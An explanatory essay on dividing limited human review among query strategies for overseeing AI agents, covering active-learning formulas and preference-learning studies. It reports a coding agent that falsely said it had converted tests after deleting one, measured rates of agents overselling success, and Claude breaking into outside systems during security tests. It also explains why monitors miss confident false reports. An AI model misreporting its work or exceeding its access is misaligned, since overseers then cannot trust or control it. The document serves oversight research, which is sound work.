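# Dividing a Fixed Human Oversight Budget Among Query Strategies

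## The problem of dividing a fixed number of human reviews

In human oversight of an AI system, people review what the system does and use their judgements to correct it or to decide how far to trust it. AI systems now act much faster than people can read, so someone has to choose which cases people see. A *query* is a case sent to a human for a label, a comparison or a judgement. The *oversight budget* is the number of queries people can handle in a period, or the hours they have for them. A *query strategy* is a rule for picking queries. There are several sensible strategies, and a review used for one is no longer available to the others.

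*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, so people read about one in a million of all transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues also infer from OpenAI's own reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs were escalated for review.

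Suppose a company's coding agent takes 1,000,000 actions a week, such as editing files, running tests and changing settings. The company's reviewers can examine 1,000 cases a week.

### One query of each kind

On Monday the agent deletes a database table during a clean-up. Three of the company's five automated monitors rate the deletion as authorised and two do not, so a reviewer reads the original instruction and decides whether it was. This is an *uncertainty-seeking query*, a case chosen because a model, or a group of models, is unsure of the answer.

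The second kind is the *adversarial query*, a case that someone found or built to make the system fail. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real failure in which an agent assigned to update a set of integration tests said it had converted them, but had deleted one that it could not get to work. An engineer at the imaginary company reads about this, builds a repository containing one test that nobody could convert, sets the agent to work on it and gives the transcript to a reviewer.

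On Wednesday, an agent that has previously worked only on web services edits the firmware of a warehouse scanner. All five monitors pass the edit with high confidence, but none has been trained on a labelled example of firmware. Sending the edit to a person is a *novelty-seeking query* because the edit is chosen for being very different from everything already labelled.

Lastly, a random number generator picks action 483,112, in which the agent renamed a variable. The reviewer approves it in half a minute. This is a *typical-case query*, and most of them are similarly routine.

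### Learning, discovery and measurement

A review can help improve a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge samples of behaviour, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgements, and the system then trains against the reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers the method at length. Labels are the scarce input, so the field borrows from *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. The Monday deletion is a good example to label because, whatever the reviewer decides, at least two monitors were wrong and can learn from the decision.

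A review can also uncover a failure that someone can then fix, and it can help measure how often failures occur. A query that serves one of these aims may do little for the other. The engineer's trick repository may expose a serious fault on the first attempt, but it can't show how often the fault occurs, because the case never arose in real work. Reviewing the renamed variable neither improves the monitors nor exposes a fault, yet in an estimate of the weekly failure rate it counts as much as a disaster drawn the same way. Pooling the two kinds of query biases the estimate. If 300 of 1,000 uncertainty-seeking queries turn out to be failures, the 30% failure rate applies to cases picked for being doubtful, not to the agent's work as a whole.

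A single transcript can show that a failure exists, but not how often it happens. Zhang reports that a language model acting as judge found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset, but in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from the coding agents at Transluce, Zhang's own organisation. Someone who had read only about the deleted test could not tell which of the two rates applied to their own agent.

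Targeted search has a related weakness, which is that the number of cases it finds can be a poor estimate of how many exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search that year for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which staff believed the model could have had internet access, and it found three incidents. Staff later found a fourth while assembling material for an outside evaluator, in a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, with Claude itself reading the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

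Even within discovery, the case most likely to be wrong need not be the one most worth reviewing. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 720 AI answers, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. One queue ranked answers by how likely they were to be wrong. Another also weighed how severe an error of that type would be and how easily a reviewer could correct it from the evidence. Both queues spent nearly every review on a wrong answer, but the first caught about 43 errors that could be repaired from the evidence, and the second about 102. However, the second queue left more of the severe errors in place, and in a breakdown by error type it included none of the answers that overstated their evidence. Fixed rules, not human reviewers, determined which errors counted as repairable, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real review teams,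 though the reversal in ranking is harder to dismiss.

### The allocation problem

Number the strategies $k = 1, \dots, 4$. Let $n_k$ be the number of queries that strategy $k$ receives, $c_k$ the cost of one such query in reviewer time, $B$ the budget, and $V_k(n_k)$ the total value of the first $n_k$ queries of that kind. The task is to choose the *split*:

$$\max_{n_1,\dots,n_4} \; \sum_k V_k(n_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k c_k n_k \le B.$$

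The function $V_k$ contains an implicit value judgement, because learning, discovery and measurement have no common unit. Somebody must decide how many repaired faults a tighter estimate of the failure rate is worth. Data cannot determine this, and two companies with identical agents could reasonably divide their reviews differently.

Once the values are fixed, a swapping argument leads to the solution. Suppose the last hour of adversarial review added 5 units of value and the last hour of typical-case review added 3. Moving an hour from the second to the first gains 2 units at no cost. Such moves stop paying only when the last hour adds the same everywhere, which in symbols is

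$$\frac{V_k'(n_k)}{c_k} = \lambda \quad \text{for every strategy that receives queries.}$$

Here $V_k'(n_k)$ is the marginal value, the amount one more query would add, and $\lambda$ is the value of one more unit of budget. A strategy whose first query would add less than $\lambda$ per unit of budget gets no queries.

The argument assumes diminishing returns, which is usually fair for human review. Reviewing the first doubtful database deletion settles a rule that covers many others, so reviewing the fiftieth near-copy adds very little. Red-teamers, who write adversarial cases, tend to find the easy failures first. Each additional random sample improves an estimate less than the one before.

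In an invented example, $V_k = a_k\sqrt{n_k}$, where $a_k$ is 4 for uncertainty-seeking queries, 2 for adversarial and novelty-seeking queries, and 1 for typical cases. Every query uses the same amount of the oversight budget.

| Split of 1,000 reviews | Uncertainty | Adversarial | Novelty | Typical | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the strongest | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 126 |
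| Equal shares | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 142 |
| Equal marginal value | 640 | 160 | 160 | 40 | 158 |

A strategy that is four times as good as another per query should not get the whole budget. In this example, even an equal split works better than giving everything to the stronger strategy. The best split also depends heavily on how long each query takes. If an adversarial query took four times as long as the others, the best number of adversarial queries would fall from 160 to about 11.

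With constant returns, the whole budget should go to the strategy with the best value per hour. Increasing returns can have the same effect, for instance when a red team needs fifty attempts to understand a system before it finds anything. The formula also assumes that the strategies' values add up, which is only roughly true. The firmware edit might have been both novel and uncertain, in which case either of two strategies could have caught it, and adding their values would count it twice.

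The whole budget is not always free to divide, either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, treats reviewer capacity as a budget but reserves human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. If 600 of the coding agent's weekly actions fell under such a rule, the company would have 400 reviews left to allocate. When the load exceeds capacity, the framework requires the operator to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers, so in the longer run the operator also chooses $B$.

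Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, work through a close relative of this problem in which the value function has a known shape. A firm has AI predictions for many survey questions and a limited number of human answers with which to correct them. For question $q$, let $w_q$ be its importance and $A_q$ the variation in human answers that remains after the firm has made the best use of the AI prediction. The weighted error after $n_q$ human answers is about $w_q A_q / n_q$, so one more answer removes about $w_q A_q / n_q^2$. Setting that equal per unit of cost across questions gives

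$$n_q \propto \sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}},$$

a rule that goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934. In the survey the authors studied, $A_q$ ran from 0.024 to 0.239 over 68 questions. At equal importance and cost, the hardest question should therefore get a little over three times as many human answers as the easiest, not ten times.

### When nobody knows the values

The firm in that study does not know $A_q$ in advance, and the coding company knows even less, because it does not know the shape of $V_k$ either. The value of searching for failures depends on which failures exist. A search that finds nothing may mean that the agent is sound or that the search was bad. Each retraining of the agent also changes the value of searching.

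Past data can sometimes help estimate which human reviews would be most useful. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) used around 3,400 conference papers, with AI and human ratings on ten aspects such as novelty and soundness, to estimate how much each set of human ratings would improve a prediction of the final review score. When these estimates guided which ratings to request, 20–30% of the human ratings predicted the score about as well as all of them. That worked because full human ratings existed to learn from. The coding company has no such data, because people have never reviewed all million actions from any week.

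Its remaining option is to learn the values while spending the budget, and this raises the old conflict between exploration and exploitation. To exploit is to put reviews where they have paid best so far. To explore is to put some where the payoff is poorly known, in order to find out. Say that after a month the reviewers have found 30 failures in 400 uncertainty-seeking queries and none in 20 novelty-seeking ones. Dropping the second strategy looks sensible, but a strategy exactly as productive as the first would come up empty in 20 tries about one time in five. If the company drops it now, it will never collect the evidence that would show the mistake. If it keeps trying, it gives up some failures that it could have caught this week. (Exploration in this sense means trying out strategies, and any of the four can be the one that needs trying.)

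Ye and colleagues tested a method that learns how difficult tasks are as human answers come in. In a simulation with 2,000 labels, its error on their planning measure came within 3.4% of what perfect knowledge would have allowed, while the error from equal shares was 36.4% above that level. On the real survey, the method matched equal shares with at most 4.5% fewer human answers. This modest saving fits the theory, in which equal shares are already close to the best split when tasks differ little in difficulty, importance and cost. Every human answer also gave the method information about the difficulty of its question, an advantage that a search for rare failures lacks.

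### Christiano's version of the problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed an early, extreme form of the question in Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*. A system predicts how a human would answer each of 100,000 questions a day, but there is time to ask the human only one. A day is bad if even one prediction is unacceptable. Which question should the human answer to minimize the number of bad days?

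Christiano measures error in bits of log loss, a penalty that grows as the predictor gives less probability to the actual answer. He assumes that over any sequence of questions the predictor loses at most 10 bits more than some good-enough predictor would, and that on a bad day its expected excess loss, summed over all 100,000 questions, is at least 1 bit. A randomly chosen question therefore has an average expected excess loss of at least a hundred-thousandth of a bit. If one such question is reviewed each day, the predictor could have 1,000,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years of them, before reaching the 10-bit limit. On the same assumptions, the coding company, which randomly reviews 1,000 of every 1,000,000 actions, could have around 10,000 bad weeks.

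Choosing questions well could do far better, but only up to a limit. Suppose there are about 1,000 candidate models, all equally likely to be right, and each disagrees with the rest on exactly one question. Each human answer can eliminate only one candidate, so Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. He notes that for a system that keeps an explicit list of candidates, standard methods achieve that figure by asking each day about the question on which the candidates disagree most. A later proposal, *a scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, restates the idea for a handful of predictors, of which one is good and the rest may be "arbitrarily evil". The human answers the questions on which the predictors disagree, and the system discards the predictors that turn out wrong.

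A modern predictor is opaque, with no list of candidates to consult. One could have it predict which questions it will answer badly, but some of those questions would teach it nothing, because the human's reply is close to a coin toss and every predictor does poorly on them. The useful questions are those where this predictor does worse than a good-enough one, and Christiano saw no clear way to estimate that gap from within the predictor. He also wanted a solution that works even when the errors are adversarial, so it can't rely on the errors happening to fall where people look.

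He left the problem open and said it might be impossible to solve. The partial results are narrow. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a learner that consults several experts, answers when those with a good record agree closely, and otherwise asks the human. Eventually every expert either predicts well or loses its good record. Such guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

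## Uncertainty-seeking and novelty-seeking queries

A program that fills a queue with doubtful or unfamiliar cases first has to score every case it might send. An *acquisition function* is a formula that scores how useful a label for a case would be. The coding company's program would score all 1,000,000 actions each week and pass the top 1,000 to the reviewers. The company could choose from several formulas, which can rank the same two actions in opposite orders.

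### Measuring doubt

Suppose a model gives probability $p_y$ to each possible answer $y$. The *entropy* of its prediction, in bits, is

$$H[p] = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y.$$

A yes-or-no prediction has an entropy of 1 bit at 50:50 and 0 bits at certainty. The *margin* is the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the second most likely, so a small margin means the two are almost equally likely. Entropy and margin rank cases by uncertainty in the same order when there are only two possible answers, but they can rank them differently when there are three. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a margin of 0 and an entropy of 1 bit, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give a margin of 0.1 and an entropy of 1.57 bits.

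Both measures describe a single prediction. The company has five monitors, so it can also measure how far they differ. Let $p_m$ be the probability that monitor $m$ gives to an action having been authorised, $M$ the number of monitors and $\bar p$ their average. One simple measure of *ensemble disagreement* is the standard deviation

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar p)^2}.$$

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced a measure that combines entropy with disagreement, under the name BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). For an ensemble it is

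$$\text{BALD} = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m].$$

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes every kind of doubt. The second is the average entropy of the monitors' separate predictions, which is the doubt that would remain if the company knew which monitor to trust. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the doubt about which monitor is right.

We can compare Monday's deletion, on which the monitors split three to two, with another for which the instruction was to "clear out whatever looks old".

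| | Five monitors' probabilities | Entropy of average | Margin | Standard deviation | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's deletion | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Vague instruction | 0.59, 0.59, 0.59, 0.59, 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.59 in both rows, so entropy and margin are the same for both cases. In the first case, the uncertainty comes from the models' lack of knowledge, because each monitor is confident but they disagree, so some of them must be wrong. In the second case, all five monitors correctly predict that reviewers would split about 59 to 41 over such an instruction, so the uncertainty is noise in the reviewers' answers.

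Suppose each of the five monitors starts with a 20% chance of being the right one. If the reviewer rules that Monday's deletion was authorised, the combined chance of the two monitors that predicted otherwise falls from 40% to about 3%. If the reviewer rules that it was unauthorised, the combined chance of the other three falls from 60% to about 7%. A ruling on the vague instruction leaves every monitor at 20%, because all five predicted it equally well. BALD equals the average drop in uncertainty about which monitor is right across the possible rulings. Computing that drop directly would require updating the monitors on every possible answer to every case. The formula above gives the same number from predictions the monitors have already made, which makes it practical for a million actions.

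This partly solves Christiano's problem that the questions a predictor does worst on may have random answers, which it can't learn from. BALD filters out those questions, and the ensemble provides a list of candidate models, which a single opaque predictor lacks. But the list is very short and may not include a good model. The vague instruction might also deserve one review because a manager who saw it could ban such instructions.

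*Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applied BALD to sorting galaxies by shape, says the formula favours "confident disagreement between possible models". Taking the top cases in a BALD ranking can still waste reviews. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that the formula was meant for choosing one case at a time and retraining after each label. Retraining a large neural network takes too long for that, so users usually take the top few hundred cases at once, which amounts to adding up their separate scores. If the agent ran Monday's clean-up in 300 repositories, the 300 deletions would have a total score of 207 bits, but no number of labels can reveal more than 2.3 bits about which of five equally likely monitors is right. *BatchBALD* scores the whole batch together, so a near-copy adds little to the total.

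Another weakness of BALD is that it rewards anything that narrows down the model's parameters, whether or not those parameters matter in use. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that a good score must also account for the inputs on which people will need predictions. For example, if the monitors disagree sharply about COBOL, BALD ranks the COBOL cases near the top even if the agent encounters the language only twice a year.

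### Doubt that affects a decision

None of these scores depends on what the company does with a prediction. Suppose a monitor may approve an action by itself or pass it to a person. Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Aware Active Learning*, give a correct automatic decision a value of 1, a wrong one a value of $-k$, and a case passed to a person a value of 0. If a decision is right with probability $\alpha$, its expected value is $\alpha - k(1-\alpha)$. That is positive only when $\alpha$ exceeds

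$$\tau = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

If an error does eight times as much harm as a correct decision does good, the monitor should act alone only when it is at least 89% confident. An action at 55% confidence goes to a person, and it would still go to a person if a label raised the confidence to 65%. Entropy and margin sampling favour these actions. Sayin and colleagues' alternative, *threshold-oriented sampling*, picks the cases whose confidence is closest to the threshold $\tau$, where a small change can determine whether the monitor or a person decides.

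The tests used four text-sorting tasks and a simple classifier, retrained after each batch of labels. The classifier reached the following values when sorting tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither, with 30 labels per batch.

| Cost of an error, $k$ | Smallest margin | Random | Closest to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.896 | 0.865 | 0.896 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.660 | 0.708 |
| 4 | 0.450 | 0.574 | 0.585 |
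| 8 | 0.191 | 0.408 | 0.502 |

When errors carry no extra penalty, choosing the most uncertain cases beats random choice. At a penalty of eight, it achieves less than half the value of random choice. Threshold-oriented sampling can also do worse than random choice, reaching 0.44 against 0.53 in sorting Wikipedia entries with $k = 4$. The formula for $\tau$ also assumes *calibrated* confidence, meaning that predictions made with 89% confidence are right 89% of the time. But the main result matters for oversight, where an error is usually much worse than a referral. A company that sends its reviewers the 50:50 cases may be improving its monitors on cases they would refer anyway.

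Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, apply similar reasoning to reward models that learn from comparisons of two responses. They rank pairs by *remaining uncertainty*, which is the half-width of the interval around the estimated difference in quality minus the size of that difference. Suppose the estimated difference is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.5 for another. Remaining uncertainty is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second, so the second ranks higher. Its interval runs from −0.4 to 0.6 and includes zero, so either response could be the preferred one. The first pair's interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5, so the preferred response is already clear, but many earlier methods would query that pair because its interval is wider.

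The saving in labels can be large in theory. Zhao and Jun give an example with $d$ unrelated comparisons, all clear except one, which has a small difference $\epsilon$. Querying the widest interval takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while their rule takes on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. For 100 comparisons and a difference of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that preferences follow a simple linear model of known form. Zhao and Jun also report gains over existing methods on real preference data.

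### Distance and density

Novelty can be scored by distance alone, without a prediction. A neural network can turn each case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that similar cases have embeddings that are close together. Let $d(x,c)$ be the distance between the embeddings of cases $x$ and $c$.

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted a *core-set*, a small set of examples such that a model trained on them does nearly as well on all the others. They had found that many of the usual scores worked poorly when a neural network needed labels in batches. The core-set method chooses the labelled set $L$ to minimise

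$$\max_x \, \min_{c \in L} \, d(x,c),$$

the distance from the most isolated case to its nearest labelled neighbour. A common shortcut is to keep adding whichever case lies farthest from everything labelled so far. Wednesday's firmware edit would come near the top of such a list.

A single outlier can dominate this objective. For example, 100 actions might lie on a line, with 60 at position 0, 39 at position 10 and one at position 100, and the budget might allow two labels. Labelling one action at 0 and one at 10 leaves the action at 100 a distance of 90 from the nearest label. Labelling one at 0 and the one at 100 reduces the largest distance from 90 to 10. The core-set rule therefore uses half the labels on one action in a hundred and leaves the 39 actions at position 10 unlabelled.

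Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, reverse the problem. Their method, ProbCover, fixes a radius $\delta$ and looks for the labels that put as many cases as possible within that distance:

$$\max_{|L| = b} \; P\Big(\bigcup_{x \in L} B_\delta(x)\Big),$$

where $b$ is the number of labels and $B_\delta(x)$ is the ball of radius $\delta$ around $x$. With a radius of 3, it picks one action at 0 and one at 10, covering 99 of the 100. Core-set insists on covering everything and makes the radius as small as it can, whereas ProbCover holds the radius fixed and covers as much as it can. An exact solution is too hard to compute, so the program repeatedly takes the case with the most uncovered neighbours. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

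A larger radius lets each ball cover more cases but makes it more likely to mix cases that need different labels. Yehuda and colleagues cluster the unlabelled data, treat the clusters as stand-in labels, and take the largest radius at which about 95% of balls contain cases from only one cluster. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (Bae, Noh and Sutherland, 2024) replaces the sharp edge of the ball with a smoother notion of coverage, and its method is much less sensitive to the choice of radius.

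TypiClust, by Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, uses density more directly. It scores how typical a case is by how close its $K$ nearest neighbours lie, with $K = 20$ in their tests:

$$\text{Typicality}(x) = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x_i \in K\text{-NN}(x)} \lVert x - x_i \rVert\right)^{-1}.$$

The most typical cases tend to be near-copies of one another, so the program first divides the data into as many clusters as there are existing and planned labels. For novelty, it then considers only the clusters that have no label yet, and it takes the most typical case from each of the largest.

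Given the same set of firmware edits, core-set might send reviewers the strangest one and TypiClust the most ordinary. The ordinary edit is probably more useful for training a monitor, because it resembles more of the edits to come. The strange edit may be the better choice for discovering failures, since a single unusual action might be the only one that mattered that week. Tests of these methods measure average accuracy, so they favour training over discovery. A set of typical cases also cannot replace a random sample for estimating how often the agent fails, because TypiClust deliberately leaves out unusual cases.

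### Few labels and many labels

Hacohen and colleagues found that the best kind of query depends on how many labels there will be. Their explanation starts with an easy region containing a share $p$ of all cases and a hard region containing the rest. Let $E(m)$ be the error in the easy region after $m$ labels there. The hard region has error $E(\alpha m)$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ a label there does the work of a tenth of a label in the easy region. With $m_1$ easy labels and $m_2$ hard ones, the total error is

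$$p\,E(m_1) + (1-p)\,E(\alpha m_2).$$

In their example, error falls exponentially, $E(m) = e^{-m}$, and the easy region has 80% of the cases. If labels are divided in proportion to traffic, additional easy labels at first reduce error at a rate of 0.8 per unit, compared with 0.02 for hard labels, so the easy region should get more than its proportional share. But the easy region's error soon falls so low that little is left to remove. Beyond about $m = 4.7$, on the example's arbitrary scale, the hard region should get more than its share.

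The equal-marginal-value rule applies here too, but with exponential curves the best shares shift as the budget grows, so a split that was right in the first month can be wrong by the end of the year. In the earlier example with square-root curves, the best shares were the same for 1,000 reviews as for 100,000. The order also depends on how common the easy region is. In this example, the hard region should come first if the easy region holds less than about 9% of the cases.

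The experiments used standard collections of photographs, including CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cats and trucks. Hacohen and colleagues let TypiClust choose 10 images to label, then trained a model on those labels together with the unlabelled images. It reached 93.2% accuracy, which they report as an improvement of 39.4% over random selection. With so few labels, the established methods, including entropy, margin, BALD and core-set, did no better than random selection. When labels were plentiful, uncertain examples became the better choice.

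Unreliable uncertainty estimates can't fully explain why uncertainty methods fail when a model has been trained on only ten images. To test this explanation, Hacohen and colleagues trained an "oracle" network on all the CIFAR-10 labels and used its margins to choose examples for a new model. They started from 10 labels, added 10 at a time, and averaged the results of 100 models. The new model did worse with the examples that were hardest for the oracle than with those chosen by ordinary uncertainty methods. Difficult examples are therefore poor early training data, at least for these networks. Hacohen and colleagues also found that TypiClust needs both of its parts. Accuracy dropped when they picked a random image from each cluster, and also when they picked typical images without clustering.

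Yehuda and colleagues found a similar reversal between density-based and distance-based selection. On CIFAR-10, ProbCover beat core-set when each chose 100 images. When the methods started with 1,000 random labels and added 1,000 chosen ones, only ProbCover clearly improved on random selection. With 5,000 random and 5,000 chosen labels, core-set improved on random selection, and ProbCover was the least effective method.

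*Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) gives rough figures for the two regimes. Typical examples suit a budget of a few labels per class, and uncertain examples suit a budget of hundreds per class. A method used in the wrong regime can do worse than random selection. The boundary between the regimes varies by task, and Hacohen and colleagues left locating it to later work. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) describes a test that a program can run before choosing a strategy.

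The coding company will have 52,000 labels after a year, but most may concern file edits and test runs, with none for firmware. It would make sense to send reviewers doubtful cases from the familiar work and typical cases from the new work. This extends the finding well beyond the evidence, which comes from photographs of ten kinds of object. Those photographs fall into neat groups with one correct label each, and it isn't clear that honest and dishonest reports from a coding agent do.

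### Preference data for language models

Language models are a harder test for these methods because the models learn so much before anyone labels a preference. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether active selection still helps. It uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. In the online version, the current model generates the pairs, so the candidates change during training.

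One study trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Each setting used 10,000 examples, 625 training steps and three random seeds. The preference labels came from AI judges ranging from DeBERTa, an old and weak reward model, to versions of GPT-5. One group of runs used random pairs. The other selected pairs in two stages, first keeping the prompts on which the model's answers had the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in the model's own implied reward.

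Active selection gave no consistent gain over random selection in win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to that of the model before preference training. With GPT-5 as judge, Qwen2.5-7B had a win rate of 54.7% when trained on random pairs and 49.0% when trained on selected pairs. With the smaller GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B had a win rate of 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with selected pairs. Selection did better in some other combinations, but the results often varied so widely between seeds that the lead means little.

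Selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing data and training on it took 181 seconds on average, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. This is a serious drawback when an AI judge can label a pair almost immediately, but a much smaller one when people do the labelling, because three extra minutes of computing would be worthwhile if it saved a reviewer even one wasted hour. For human oversight, the lack of improvement is therefore the more important result.

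Selection did seem to reduce the loss of general abilities that occurred in some runs as the model learned to produce answers the judge would choose. The loss was worst when Gemma-2B, a small Google model, was trained for harmlessness. With random pairs, its average score on standard tests fell by 9.6 percentage points under one judge and 12.4 under another, while with selected pairs the changes were +0.1 and −0.4. In one documented collapse, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from about 206 characters to nothing by step 500, and the judge still chose the empty answers more than 70% of the time.

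This protection is far from certain, because the averages cover only three seeds and include a few disastrous runs. On the general instructions, with the reward model Skywork as judge, Gemma-2B lost over 9 points on average under either method. With DeBERTa as judge on the same data, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variation in fragile settings, and the data don't seem to support a stronger claim.

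In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gathered responses to each prompt from 30 language models. They used an ensemble to predict the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that prediction, and sent one pair per prompt to an AI judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the chosen pairs and, separately, a reward model. With their best rules for choosing pairs, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random pairs.

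Seeking uncertainty did not produce the gain. The following results are improvements over the starting model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, after training on each full dataset.

| How the program chose the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
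| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large model against a small one (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The most uncertain comparisons produced a worse fine-tuned model than random ones. Pairs with a big difference in quality worked well, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that such pairs give a clearer signal than two answers that are almost equally good. DeltaQwen needs no judge, because it assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model answers better than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. It produced the best fine-tuned model but by far the worst reward model.

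Oh and colleagues' rule also favored pairs with a large estimated gap in quality, so that goal alone can't explain the different outcomes. One likely reason is the supply of candidates. A single model's answers to one prompt tend to be of similar quality, while 30 models of different sizes produce both excellent and terrible ones. The teams also estimated quality differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained a separate ensemble to predict it and updated the ensemble as labels came in, while Oh and colleagues used the reward implied by the model being trained. Neither team tested these differences separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

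An earlier positive result fits the same pattern. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, generated several answers to each prompt, used a reward model to estimate the probability that each answer would beat each other one, and computed the variance of those probabilities. The variance is zero when every comparison is a toss-up and high when some answers clearly beat others. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human annotations, but the dataset, UltraFeedback, consists of feedback from an AI model.

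These results seem to conflict with Zhao and Jun's advice to query near-ties, but the two approaches serve different models. A reward model has to order even close pairs correctly, so labels on close pairs help it. A model learning how to answer may gain more from a clear contrast between good and bad answers. The table weakly supports this explanation. The most uncertain comparisons did at least as well as random ones for the reward model and much worse for the fine-tuned model. But the reward-model difference of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant, and comparisons with large quality gaps worked best for the reward model too.

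The coding company should therefore be careful about using one queue to train both a monitor and the agent, since a doubtful deletion may be a good training example for the monitor but a poor one for the agent. The company also can't assume that the savings in these studies carry over to its own reviewers, because AI judges labelled the data in both *Random Is Hard to Beat* and *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, no coding tasks and no model above 7 billion parameters. They leave open what would happen with frontier models, which typically have 70 billion or more.

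### Confident errors in familiar-looking cases

Suppose the agent falsely reports a deleted test as converted, as in Zhang's case. The report reads like thousands that reviewers have approved, and all five monitors give a probability of 0.97 that it is honest, so the entropy is 0.19 bits and the standard deviation and BALD are both zero. The monitors' confidence is well above a threshold of 0.89, and the report's embedding is in the middle of a dense group of approved reports. The action would reach a reviewer only if it ranked in the top 0.1% of a queue, and all of these scores rank it far lower.

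BALD fails here because it treats agreement among the monitors as a sign that they know the answer. Monitors that learned from the same labels can make the same mistake, and then their agreement shows only that they share a gap in what they learned. A sixth monitor with the same training would probably also accept the false report with confidence.

For novelty, Yehuda and colleagues provide a useful way to see the problem. They consider a simple classifier that gives each case the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, and they prove that

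$$\text{error} \le \big(1 - P(C)\big) + \big(1 - \pi(\delta)\big).$$

Here $P(C)$ is the share of cases within distance $\delta$ of a label, and $\pi(\delta)$, the *purity*, is the share of cases whose neighbours within that distance all need the same label as they do. With 99% coverage and 95% purity, the error could be as high as 6%. At that radius, further novelty-seeking queries can remove only the 1 percentage point from uncovered cases. The other 5 points come from honest and dishonest reports that are within $\delta$ of each other. A smaller radius might separate them, but covering the same share of cases would then take many more labels.

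Estimating purity in advance doesn't expose the problem either, because ProbCover's estimate uses clusters as stand-in labels, so a false report inside a cluster of honest ones counts as pure. A mistaken label can make matters worse because, as Shafir and colleagues point out, coverage methods treat each labelled case as representative of its neighbourhood. If a reviewer mistakenly approves one false report, the program marks similar reports as covered and sends the next reviewer elsewhere.

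## Adversarial queries and red teaming

None of the scores described so far detects the agent's false report about a deleted test. An engineer can still expose the fault by creating the conditions for it, as with the repository whose one test nobody could convert. *Red teaming* is the organised form of this work, in which people, other AI models or both search for cases where a system fails. The name comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy.

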